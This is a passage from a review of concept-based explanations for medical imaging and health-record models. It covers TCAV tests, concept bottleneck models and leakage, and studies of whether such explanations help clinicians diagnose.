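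The remaining TCAV scores largely agreed with dermatology textbooks. A regular grid of pigment and regular dots raised the score for a mole. Irregular streaks, irregular dots, regression structures and a blue-whitish veil lowered it and raised the score for melanoma. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses the concepts much as dermatologists do.

Lucieri and colleagues' concept examples make that conclusion less secure. All 823 images in the larger set showed either a melanoma or a mole, and a blue-whitish veil is a strong sign of melanoma. A classifier that separates images with a veil from images without one will also partly separate melanomas from moles. Moving along the classifier's vector could therefore raise the melanoma score even if the network had never learned to recognise a veil. They balanced the number of images with and without each concept, but they do not describe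 balancing the diagnoses. Comparing melanomas that have a veil with melanomas that don't would have been a stricter test.

The signs of melanoma also raised the score for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, which adds to the doubt. Lucieri and colleagues point out that some keratoses do have dots and blue-grey areas, so the network may have learned a real link. But the same pattern would appear if the vectors mostly pointed away from moles.

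### Kidney injury in intensive care

*Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) extended TCAV to concepts that unfold over time, using the records of 47,296 adults in intensive care. The network used the medicines, laboratory results and vital signs recorded each hour to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the next 48 hours. Its AUC was 0.80.

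A concept in such records spans a period of time, unlike a concept in a single picture. The researchers matched patients who had the concept with controls who did not, using age, sex, length of stay and other characteristics, and marked a time window for each patient. They compared three ways of training the vector: on the activations at the end of the window, on those at every step, and on the change from start to end. Training on every step in the last 24 hours worked best at other times too. They had first tested the method on artificial data with two planted concepts, where it correctly found that each concept affected only its own outcome.

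Mincu and colleagues began with a deliberately circular concept, kidney injury itself, which raised the predicted risk as it should. They then tested treatment with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys. The patients with and without NSAID treatment all developed kidney injury, so the vector could not simply separate patients by whether they had the injury. The effect on the prediction was small and unclear. They could not tell whether the network hardly used the information or the vector did not represent the drugs properly.

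Antibiotics had a clearer influence. The researchers had chosen them as a stand-in for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that often damages the kidneys. But some antibiotics can also damage the kidneys, so the result doesn't show whether the network had picked up sepsis or the effect of the drugs.

The researchers also tested patients' sex as a concept, because an earlier model of the same kind had done worse on women. This network did about equally well on both sexes, and none of the classifiers predicted sex from its activations significantly better than chance. Mincu and colleagues warn against concluding that the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the window may have missed the relevant changes.

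The paper also ranks single inputs by removing each in turn. The most important was a warming blanket, which would give a doctor little idea of what to do, whereas a concept such as "harmful drug" at least suggests an action. However, the paper cautions that a user can keep adjusting the concept examples until the expected result appears.

### Why so few faults?

Most of these studies confirmed that the networks use textbook signs: contrast in the nuclei, slow filling of the heart, and irregular streaks on a mole. Only the retinopathy study found a probable fault. Medical networks may mostly learn the right signs, but the choice of concepts is also a likely reason for these results. A researcher who tests only textbook signs can find that a network ignores one or weighs it wrongly, but not that it relies on something else, such as the ruler that dermatologists place beside suspicious moles.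 The test would detect that only if the researcher included "ruler" as a concept.

Concept tests can detect unwanted associations in a model. In the paper that included the retinopathy study, Kim and colleagues also tested general image classifiers for gender and race, and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". The closest equivalent among the medical studies was the test for sex in the kidney study, which was inconclusive.

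### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work has checked the vectors themselves. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a preliminary study of chest X-rays, describes a vector for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in the activations of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Adding the vector exaggerates the signs of an enlarged heart in the reconstructed X-ray, and subtracting it reduces them. The researchers also compared vectors learned within one dataset and across datasets to see whether they captured the condition or only the quirks of one collection. The early skin study would have benefited from the same check. However, an autoencoder does not make diagnoses, so the study cannot show what a diagnostic model uses.

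*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) examines individual units in mammography networks and reports some that respond selectively to calcifications and others that respond to breast implants. Implants are not a sign of cancer, so a list of diagnostic signs would probably have left them out. By comparing networks with different training, the study also identifies clinically important features that the networks represent poorly, which is more useful to a developer than confirming another sign.

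Sparse autoencoders learn their features without a predefined list of concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained them on the outputs of large, general-purpose medical image models. The features could reproduce up to 94 per cent of the variation in those outputs. In the best case, ten features recovered 87.8 per cent of the performance that the original outputs, with more than 1,500 numbers, achieved on later prediction tasks. An explanation based on ten features is short enough for a person to read. Those features contain much of the information relevant to the task, but a diagnostic model built on the original numbers may still rely on different information.

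Wesp and colleagues used a language model to describe the features, and these descriptions are a weak point of the approach. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing studies of vision models for judging descriptions by eye or by a similarity score between image and text. Neither method shows whether a description describes the feature accurately.

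*Glyph* (2026), a system for finding disease-related concepts in clinical data, has a stricter requirement. A feature counts as interpretable only if its description can be used to tell examples with the feature from those without it at least 75 per cent of the time. The researchers chose this threshold because earlier work had found features from radiology images hard to interpret. Features from written clinical text did well, as expected, because the text already describes the findings. In one case, radiologists looked at the images retrieved for a concept and found patients with severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. The researchers interpreted only concepts with a significant link to a future disease.

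The same technique has spread to other kinds of medical model. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies it to a model that handles both text and images, and cites a 2024 workshop paper that applied it to a pathology model. In pathology, labelling is still the main burden of methods that start from named concepts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, describes a trade-off in which someone has to label signs such as dead tissue or dividing cells, and in return clinicians get explanations they can check directly.

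Brain imaging research still relies more on other kinds of explanation than on concept-based ones. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) surveyed about 409 studies from 2017 to 2025. They write that medical imaging more often uses explanations of single predictions, such as the brain regions behind one patient's Alzheimer's diagnosis. They also note that an earlier large review of neuroimaging did not discuss concept-based explanations. Concept-based explanations may be less common partly because many psychiatric disorders have no agreed signs on a brain scan, whereas dermatologists have an agreed list of signs for melanoma. Researchers often train networks on brain scans in the hope of finding such signs.

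## Can a diagnosis be made to pass through clinical concepts?

Testing a trained network for clinical signs does not prevent it from also relying on other information. A concept bottleneck model is meant to prevent this by computing the diagnosis from concept values alone. In practice, those values can encode information beyond the concepts they are named for, and some recent medical systems with "bottleneck" in their names also let information reach the diagnosis without passing through the concepts.

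### Grading knees

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. Their models predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate how severe the arthritis looks. The grade normally runs from 0 to 4, but the researchers merged the two lowest levels to make a scale from 0 to 3.

The ten concepts were joint-space narrowing, bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone), recorded separately for different parts of the knee. The paper's main text also mentions calcification, but the researchers dropped calcification, cysts and attrition (worn-down bone) because at least 95 per cent of the training X-rays did not show these signs. Keeping them had made the predicted grades less accurate.

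The best bottlenecks had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, so passing through the concepts did not reduce accuracy here. Replacing two concept values with the recorded ones cut the error to about 0.3. The researchers replaced concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though they did not test this.

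The recorded values also have a flaw that may make the corrections look more useful than they are. Radiologists assessed spurs and sclerosis only in people who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A "corrected" spur value could therefore reveal that a person never developed arthritis during the study, which a single X-ray can't show. Joint-space narrowing doesn't have this problem, because radiologists recorded it for everyone.

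Joint-space narrowing may also matter most for the grade. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system that measures several signs separately and computes the grade from them. Removing the joint-space evidence reduced the share of knees it graded correctly from 88 to 0 per cent for grade 4 and from 76 to 19 per cent for grade 3. Radiologists also rely on narrowing for these grades. But the system was poor at grading bone spurs, with an average agreement of 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it may have depended on joint space partly because its other evidence was weak.

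### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the bottleneck's two parts, g (from image to concepts) and f (from concepts to answer).

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the recorded concepts from the X-ray, and f learns to predict the grade from the recorded concepts. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns to predict the grade from g's outputs, including their mistakes.
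- **Joint:** g and f learn together by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

A large λ keeps the concept values close to the recorded ones. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose ten middle-layer units need not match the concepts.

Suppose severity equals the size of a bone spur, and g always outputs half the true size. For a spur of size 2, g outputs 1. An independently trained f has learned that severity equals spur size, so it predicts 1, which is too low. If a radiologist corrects g's output to 2, f predicts 2, which is right. A sequentially trained f has learned to double g's output, so it correctly predicts 2 without a correction. But after the same correction it predicts 4, which is too high.

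This trade-off was milder in the knee results. Without corrections, the independent model had a typical error of 0.435, slightly higher than the other two models' 0.418. When the researchers corrected all ten concept values, the independent model had the lowest error.

The form of f also affects how well corrections work. When Koh and colleagues replaced their small three-layer network with a single weighted sum, corrections became less effective, even though the two models had been about equally accurate before any corrections. They could not explain why. A developer who wants clinicians to correct a model therefore has to test the effect of corrections directly, because good accuracy on the concepts and the diagnosis doesn't guarantee that corrections will work.

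### How a diagnosis leaks through a concept

Joint training can also encourage leakage. Suppose a skin-lesion model has one concept, "irregular border", and g scores it between 0 and 1.

| Lesion | Border | Diagnosis | Score for "irregular border" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Irregular | Melanoma | 0.92 |
| B | Irregular | Mole | 0.90 |
| C | Regular | Melanoma | 0.12 |
| D | Regular | Mole | 0.10 |

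Rounded to one decimal place, every score describes the border correctly. The border alone is useless for diagnosis in this example, since half of the lesions with each kind of border are melanomas. But the second decimal is 2 for every melanoma and 0 for every mole, so a flexible f can diagnose all four lesions correctly. A dermatologist who sees 0.92 next to "melanoma" will naturally conclude that the diagnosis was based on the border, although lesion B, a mole, has the same kind of border.

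Leakage also means that correcting a concept can make the diagnosis wrong. If the dermatologist confirms that lesion A has an irregular border and sets the score to 1.00, the second decimal becomes 0 and f changes its output from the correct diagnosis to "mole".

Knab and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption built into these models that, once the concepts c are known, the image x adds no further information about the answer y (y ⊥ x | c). If the list of concepts is incomplete, the missing information is either lost or encoded in the concept scores. Joint training rewards correct answers, so it favours encoding the information in the scores unless λ is large enough to prevent this.

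In one of Koh and colleagues' knee models, trained jointly with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, replacing the model's concept values with the recorded ones slightly increased its error, much as in the example. Leakage would explain this, but so would concept values on the wrong scale, as in the bone-spur example.

Their experiments with photographs of 200 bird species, which used 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts, suggest the same. The joint model got 19.9 per cent of species wrong and the sequential model 24.3 per cent, yet their concept errors were almost the same (3.1 and 3.4 per cent). The joint model's concept scores probably carried some information about the species beyond the attributes. Correcting concepts also helped the joint model less than the independent one, although Koh and colleagues attribute part of that difference to the way they had to enter the corrections. The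 polyp model described earlier also hints at this, because it still diagnosed well when its 62 concept values were not tied to particular meanings.

None of these results measures leakage directly. A stricter test would train one classifier to predict the diagnosis from the model's concept scores and another to predict it from the true concept labels. If the first classifier did better, the scores would have to contain information that the labels lack.

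There are several possible remedies, and each has a price:

- Independent training prevents f from learning to read the extra digits, because f sees only recorded values during training. On the birds, it raised the error from the joint model's 19.9 per cent to 24.0.
- Rounding every score to yes or no removes the digits, but also removes honest uncertainty about a borderline sign. Koh and colleagues tried a milder change, giving f probabilities instead of unlimited scores. Corrections then worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.
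- A longer list of concepts leaves less information to leak, but Knab and colleagues warn that it also makes the model harder to inspect.
- A separate path from the image to the answer means that the extra information doesn't have to hide in the named scores. Koh and colleagues point out that this path may also carry the named concepts, so correcting a concept's value no longer fully corrects the model.

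### Recent medical systems

*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) uses words as the bottleneck between image and diagnosis. An image-text model scores a skin image against phrases for clinical concepts, and a threshold turns each score into present or absent. A language model then receives the names of the concepts, without the numerical scores, and chooses between melanoma and mole. A clinician can correct the list of concepts by editing the text.

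They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles that a model classifies correctly. The best combinations beat a conventional bottleneck by about 8 points on PH², 1.5 on Derm7pt and 5 on HAM10000, three public collections of skin images. The margin on PH² is uncertain because each round of testing used 40 images, 6 to 12 of them melanomas. Replacing all the predicted concepts with the recorded ones improved the diagnoses on all three collections, but this again simulates a clinician who makes no mistakes.

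Patrício and colleagues also tried adding worked examples to the language model's instructions. With a single example, balanced accuracy on PH² reached 85.05 per cent. The examples are the training images that look most like the new one, and each is given with its diagnosis. The language model could copy the diagnosis of a similar lesion, so its answer no longer has to depend on the concepts.

*Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and Chen, 2024) makes up for incomplete lists of concepts by adding concepts that have no labels or names. The model learns these alongside the expert concepts, and is penalised when they resemble the expert concepts or each other. On 827 images of moles and melanomas from Derm7pt, it reached an AUC of 0.940 and an accuracy of 88.2 per cent, and beat an ordinary network by 1 to 2 points on every measure of diagnosis.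 It also beat the ordinary network on SkinCon, breast ultrasound and lung nodules.

The unnamed concepts are a weakness in what looks like an explainable model with no loss of accuracy. The model generally did best when it had as many unnamed concepts as there were possible diagnoses. This would be expected if each unnamed concept simply stood for a diagnosis, but Wang and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether it did. They list putting these concepts into words as future work.

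In a later paper with the same title, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) take the additional concepts from a bank built from medical literature, which should make the concepts easier to check. Because the method is different, the 2024 figures may not apply to it.

Ali and colleagues chose the separate path for their lung-nodule network. It predicts eight attributes that radiologists rate, such as spiculation and texture, but computes malignancy as

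score = score from image features + w × score from concepts

where w is a weight that the network learns. On 158 test nodules the AUC was 0.94. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with zeros, with averages, with another patient's values and with the radiologists' own ratings. None of these changes altered a single diagnosis, and the largest average change in the predicted probability of malignancy was 0.0025. A radiologist who corrected this network's concepts would be wasting her time. Ali and colleagues accordingly describe it as concept-guided and not as a strict bottleneck.

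*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents MedCBR, a system for breast ultrasound and mammography. It predicts both the concepts and the diagnosis directly from the image, so the diagnosis does not pass through the concepts. During training, an image-text model writes a report on each image using the known concepts, the diagnosis and the radiologists' guideline. A second model learns to match images to these reports and to make both predictions. A language model then writes an explanation from the predicted diagnosis, the predicted concepts and the guideline. The AUC was 0.942 for ultrasound and 0.840 for mammography.

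The written explanation is therefore a justification of a diagnosis that another part of the system has already made. A radiologist scored the explanations for 20 cases on how well they interpreted the concepts, combined them and assigned a risk category. MedCBR scored between 80 and 98 per cent. MedGemma, a medical image-text model that worked from the image and guideline without predicted concepts, scored 99 or 100 per cent on every measure, but it found only 35 per cent of the cancers on ultrasound and 45 per cent on mammograms. High scores for reasoning evidently don't show that an explanation fits the image. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that such models mention whichever concepts make for a simple story.

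### Moving to another hospital

Concepts might help a model stay accurate at a new hospital, where scanners, patients and annotation habits may differ, since a spiculated nodule is spiculated whichever machine scans it. Koh and colleagues tested the general idea on bird images, pasting each species onto one kind of background for training and shuffling the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for both the joint and independent bottlenecks. Many species share each attribute, so during training the attributes appeared against many backgrounds and were less tied to any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and testing.

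In medicine, a new scanner can also make the concepts harder to detect. Ali and colleagues applied their lung network, without retraining, to 536 nodules from a separate collection called LNDb. The AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the network found 64 per cent of malignant nodules, down from 87 per cent. Training with clinical concepts did not make the network robust. It may still have helped, but the researchers compared versions with and without concept labels only on the original collection, so its effect on the LNDb results is unknown.

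### What the bottleneck costs

Claims that concepts no longer reduce accuracy often conflate two uses of concepts. A developer can use concept labels as an additional training signal, and can also require the diagnosis to pass through the concepts. Three of the studies tested these uses separately.

| Task | Measure | No concept labels | Concept labels, no bottleneck | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
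| Knee severity (Koh and colleagues) | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.441 | 0.425 | 0.418 |
| Bird species (Koh and colleagues) | Share wrong (lower is better) | 0.175 | 0.162 | 0.199 |
| Lung nodules (Ali and colleagues) | AUC (higher is better) | 0.906 | 0.953 | 0.944 |
| Breast ultrasound (Harmanani and colleagues) | AUC (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.918 |
| Mammography (Harmanani and colleagues) | AUC (higher is better) | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.818 |

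Adding concept labels improved the result or made no difference in every row. Forcing the answer through the concepts then made the result worse in every row except the one for knees. Most of the medical differences are small. The differences in the two breast comparisons are close in size to the variation between runs, and the lung figures come from 162 nodules and one training run per version.

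Models with similar AUCs can also differ in ways that matter in a clinic. Ali and colleagues set each version of the lung network to find at least 90 per cent of malignant nodules. At that setting, the strict bottleneck correctly identified 80.7 per cent of the benign nodules, and the version that relied on image features identified 91.2 per cent. With 114 benign nodules, that works out at 22 false alarms for the strict bottleneck and 10 for the other version.

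Knee grading is probably an exception because radiologists decide the grade from these same signs, so the concepts contain nearly everything the model needs. In the breast datasets, the diagnosis came from pathology, and a tumour may have visible traits that the standard list leaves out. The loss of accuracy is now small on several medical tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that it has disappeared. MedCBR and the 2024 concept complement model outperformed ordinary networks, but MedCBR lets the diagnosis bypass the concepts, and the complement model adds concepts that nobody can name.

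Labelling concepts still takes a lot of work, but it can reduce the number of images a model needs. On knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data (about 6,000 images with ten concept values each) did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it (roughly 25,000 images). Wang and colleagues' 2024 model performed reasonably well with more than about 200 fully labelled images. For MedCBR, a radiologist marked 15 concepts for every lesion in the main ultrasound collection, and Harmanani and colleagues list this dependence on labels as a limitation.

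Concepts generated from text avoid most of that work, but they can be a poor substitute. When Harmanani and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind on breast ultrasound, its AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.918 for their strict bottleneck trained on the radiologist's labels. Patrício and colleagues got better results on skin images without labelling concepts themselves, but their best image-text models had already been trained on such images. The general-purpose and broadly biomedical models they tried tended to classify everything as a mole.

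## Do concept explanations help clinicians?

Experiments on correcting a model's concepts have mostly used the dataset's own labels in place of a doctor's corrections. Studies with real doctors are harder to interpret, because "help" can mean that a doctor likes an explanation, understands it or makes a better diagnosis with it. A questionnaire can measure whether doctors like an explanation and, less reliably, whether they understand it, but not whether it improves their diagnoses.

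*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of AI models for medical images. The studies came from 5,687 records screened in a search of five databases up to November 2025. Thirty-seven used attribution methods, usually heatmaps. Eleven used examples, such as similar past cases, and only six used concepts.

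The studies were small, with a median of 10 participants. Together they had 861 participants, or 743 without the 118 people in one study who were not medical experts. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 per cent of the studies as having a high risk of bias and 15 per cent as having a low risk, although their ratings add up to 52 studies instead of 51. They automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk.

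Most research doesn't test whether explanations help clinicians. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* found that only 17 of 387 studies evaluated their explanations rather than just presenting them.

The review's results for all kinds of explanation look encouraging until the last row:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
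|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Less reliance on wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The row for diagnostic decisions also overstates how much explanations help. One of its positive examples is a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain MRI scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant.

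### Whether clinicians like them

The largest of the concept-based studies is *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025). To track a fetus's growth, clinicians estimate its weight from ultrasound measurements of the head, abdomen and thigh bone, which are reliable only if the image shows the right cross-section. Bashir, Lin and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model that checks the image. It outlines the anatomy and scores concepts such as symmetry, magnification and how clearly the ends of the thigh bone show.

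Forty-six clinicians from six hospitals looked at 12 pictures with the model's output. They found the concept explanations useful in 75.0 per cent of their judgements (412 of 549) and the outlines useful in 72.4 per cent (399 of 551). Bashir and colleagues recorded real scans to test the model, but the clinicians rated its usefulness from sample pictures, and the researchers did not measure whether the explanations improved anyone's scanning. Ud Din and colleagues give the same percentages, yet list this as one of only four studies that tested explanations in real patient encounters.

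The details are less encouraging than the overall figure. Trainees, who probably have the most to learn from feedback, found the explanations useful 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.1 per cent for experts. Clinicians also tended to find the output less useful when the picture quality was poor, which is when they most need advice. In a separate check, two experts agreed with all the concept explanations for 74.2 per cent of 120 pictures. The usefulness ratings don't distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones, so clinicians may have rated some incorrect ones as useful.

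*Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) describes a pilot study that tested the same type of model in a clinic, partly to prepare for randomised trials.

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* by Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), five gastroenterologists answered a questionnaire about a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. Three were positive about ordinary heatmaps, three about TCAV scores and two about separate heatmaps for each concept. These answers don't show a clear preference, but Ud Din and colleagues also write, citing this study, that gastroenterologists preferred concept explanations to heatmaps.

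They also preferred different explanations. One chose ordinary heatmaps, and another a chart showing which concepts matter for groups of similar images. A third would use ordinary heatmaps to find abnormalities and concept heatmaps to characterise them. The fourth wanted a combination of methods, and the fifth wanted no explanations during procedures. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for clinical use but could be valuable to developers.

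One of the doctors thought TCAV scores would be useful for checking whether a network relies on the right patterns, but in this study they would have been falsely reassuring. TCAV found no significant effect for the concept "instrument", which made medical sense because instruments appear in both normal and abnormal images. The concept heatmaps, however, suggested the network treated instruments as a sign of a normal image.

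To check, Storås and colleagues pasted instruments into images that had none. The network's accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3 to 78.3 per cent, while its accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9 to 96.7 per cent. Pasting alone could confuse a network, but the errors went in the direction the concept heatmaps had suggested. Doctors could not have discovered this effect from the TCAV chart, even if they liked the chart.

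### Whether they diagnose better

Ud Din and colleagues' main evidence that concepts work better than heatmaps is a study of prostate MRI. *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that explains its results using features from PI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. According to the review, seven radiologists used the system, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their PI-RADS scores.

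The review contrasts this with two studies by Gulum and colleagues, each with 10 radiologists. In the first, from 2022, heatmaps and similar explanations did not help radiologists find lesions. In the second, *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* (2024), radiologists rated such explanations poorly, mainly because the explanations highlighted the wrong places.

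Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. But these were separate studies with different designs, and the heatmaps may have failed because they were inaccurate. Concept explanations with the wrong signs might have done just as badly. The radiologists in the 2024 study wanted explanations to be precise, consistent and robust against noise, and a concept explanation can fail on all three.

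The comparison also leaves out *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection* (Trombley, Gulum and colleagues, 2022), which reports that explanations with an estimate of their uncertainty improved radiologists' detection of lesions by up to 20 per cent. This was a pilot study, but it suggests that explanations without clinical concepts can also help.

A 2024 study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, was better designed to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of its explanations. Chanda and colleagues first had clinicians diagnose images without the AI and mark the signs they saw. The clinicians then saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, and finally with the signs the AI had identified. The study is missing from Ud Din and colleagues' review, possibly because their search included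 terms for surveys and questionnaires.

The gains in the paper's title are in trust and confidence, not accuracy. A doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis is worse off. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites an earlier review's argument that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trusted the AI more when it named the same signs they had. They measured the overlap as

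overlap = 2 × number of shared signs / (signs marked by the clinician + signs named by the AI)

If a clinician marks three signs and the AI names two of them and no others, the overlap is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. For the 871 images on which clinician and AI made the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its square is less than 0.01, so overlap accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how the trust ratings ranked. Even a stronger correlation might only have shown that clinicians trusted the AI more when it agreed with them.

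*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a similar three-stage experiment that did measure performance. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images per stage. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the AI's estimate and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.6), but with so few people, the test would miss a true effect of that size about nine times in ten. The explanations were prototypes, which count as concepts only under a broad definition such as Poeta and colleagues'.

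Studies that don't separate the effect of a model's detections from the effect of its explanations can make the explanations look more effective than they are. For example, *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening* reports that a diagram based on a neural network raised trainee doctors' AUC from 0.616 to 0.748. That increase combines the effects of what the network detected and how the diagram presented it.

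### When the AI is wrong

An explanation could reduce automation bias by making the AI's mistakes easier to spot, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Hamm and colleagues, quoted in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, suggest that showing PI-RADS features may help readers identify obvious misclassifications. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) says that limited transparency may increase automation bias.

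Ud Din and colleagues found six studies that tested this directly. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one found no effect and one was mixed. Most of the evidence concerns heatmaps and other scores of importance:

- In a 2025 study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases. Adding detail to the explanations, including maps of the tumour's location, made their diagnoses less accurate than the simplest version of the AI's output did.
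- Bergomi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations including importance scores with 10 clinicians, who followed the AI 86 per cent of the time. The review describes this figure once as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases and once as compliance in general. The first would be much more worrying.
- In Jin and colleagues' experiment, 31 per cent of the changes that neurosurgeons made in response to heatmaps were wrong.
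- An eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024) found that physicians did not pay more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

The mixed result bears most directly on concepts. Gallée and colleagues (2024) gave six participants explanations that combined scores for named attributes with prototypes, and these raised their confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. The finding is tentative because the study was so small, and the attributes and prototypes may have had different effects. Ud Din and colleagues discuss the study in their section on attribution methods, and this placement makes the evidence on concepts look more favourable than it is.

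They also write that example-based and concept-based methods support good decisions without the complacency that heatmaps encourage. For concept-based methods, they cite the fetal ultrasound and gastroenterology studies, but neither tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice. The review's list of studies on automation bias includes none of the studies it lists as using TCAV or a concept bottleneck.

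In a larger experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps combined with numerical attributes made the radiologists rely less on incorrect suggestions. The review discusses this experiment separately because researchers had designed the explanations by hand. The results therefore can't show how well an AI model's own explanations work, but they suggest that adding attributes to a heatmap doesn't automatically make radiologists more critical.

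The two positive results came from explanations that gave doctors something to compare. In 2024, Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 readers similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In 2025, they showed 10 readers evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and how well trust matched the AI's reliability. A concept explanation could use this format by listing the signs against the AI's diagnosis as well as those that support it.

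### What a decisive trial would compare

A decisive trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the AI's diagnosis alone, with a heatmap, or with concepts. All three groups would use the same AI model on the same cases, including some it gets wrong. Ud Din and colleagues found no randomised controlled trials among their 51 studies. The closest was a randomised experiment with the 118 non-experts, which compared altered images with two kinds of heatmap.

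The results need to be separate for the AI's correct and incorrect answers, because overall accuracy can hide automation bias. It is

overall accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × W

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, R is the clinicians' accuracy on those cases and W is their accuracy on the others. Suppose concepts make clinicians readier to agree with the AI, so that R rises and W falls:

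| Made-up example | R | W | Overall accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Overall accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| AI with concepts | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

A trial at the first hospital that measured only overall accuracy would show that concepts help. At the second hospital, where the AI is less accurate, the same change in behaviour makes diagnosis slightly worse. This could easily happen in practice, since models such as Ali and colleagues' lung-nodule network can lose accuracy on scans from a new source.

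The AI must also make enough mistakes to measure W, but not so many that clinicians stop trusting it altogether. A fourth group could see concept values from a different patient. If that group did as well as the group shown the correct values, the benefit would have come from seeing an explanation of any kind, not from the information about the patient.

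## What have scientists found inside models of proteins, cells and weather?

Doctors mostly want to know whether a model relies on signs they already trust. Scientists often want to know this too, but they also hope to learn something new from the model. A network trained on 30 million cells, or on satellite images of most of the planet's land, may have picked up a pattern that nobody has described. Schut and colleagues had a similar hope for chess.

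Researchers can check for a known concept by comparing the model with a textbook or a database. A new concept won't be in either, so they have to test it on new data or in a laboratory.

### The eye of a cyclone

Researchers at the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, carried out an early check for a known concept. In *Interpretable AI for Deep Learning−Based Meteorological Applications*, Sprague, Wendoloski and Guch (2019) aimed to test whether a network that estimates the strength of tropical cyclones learns physically relevant features. The results are in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Application to Tropical Cyclone CNN*, a set of slides by Wendoloski, Sprague and colleagues (2018).

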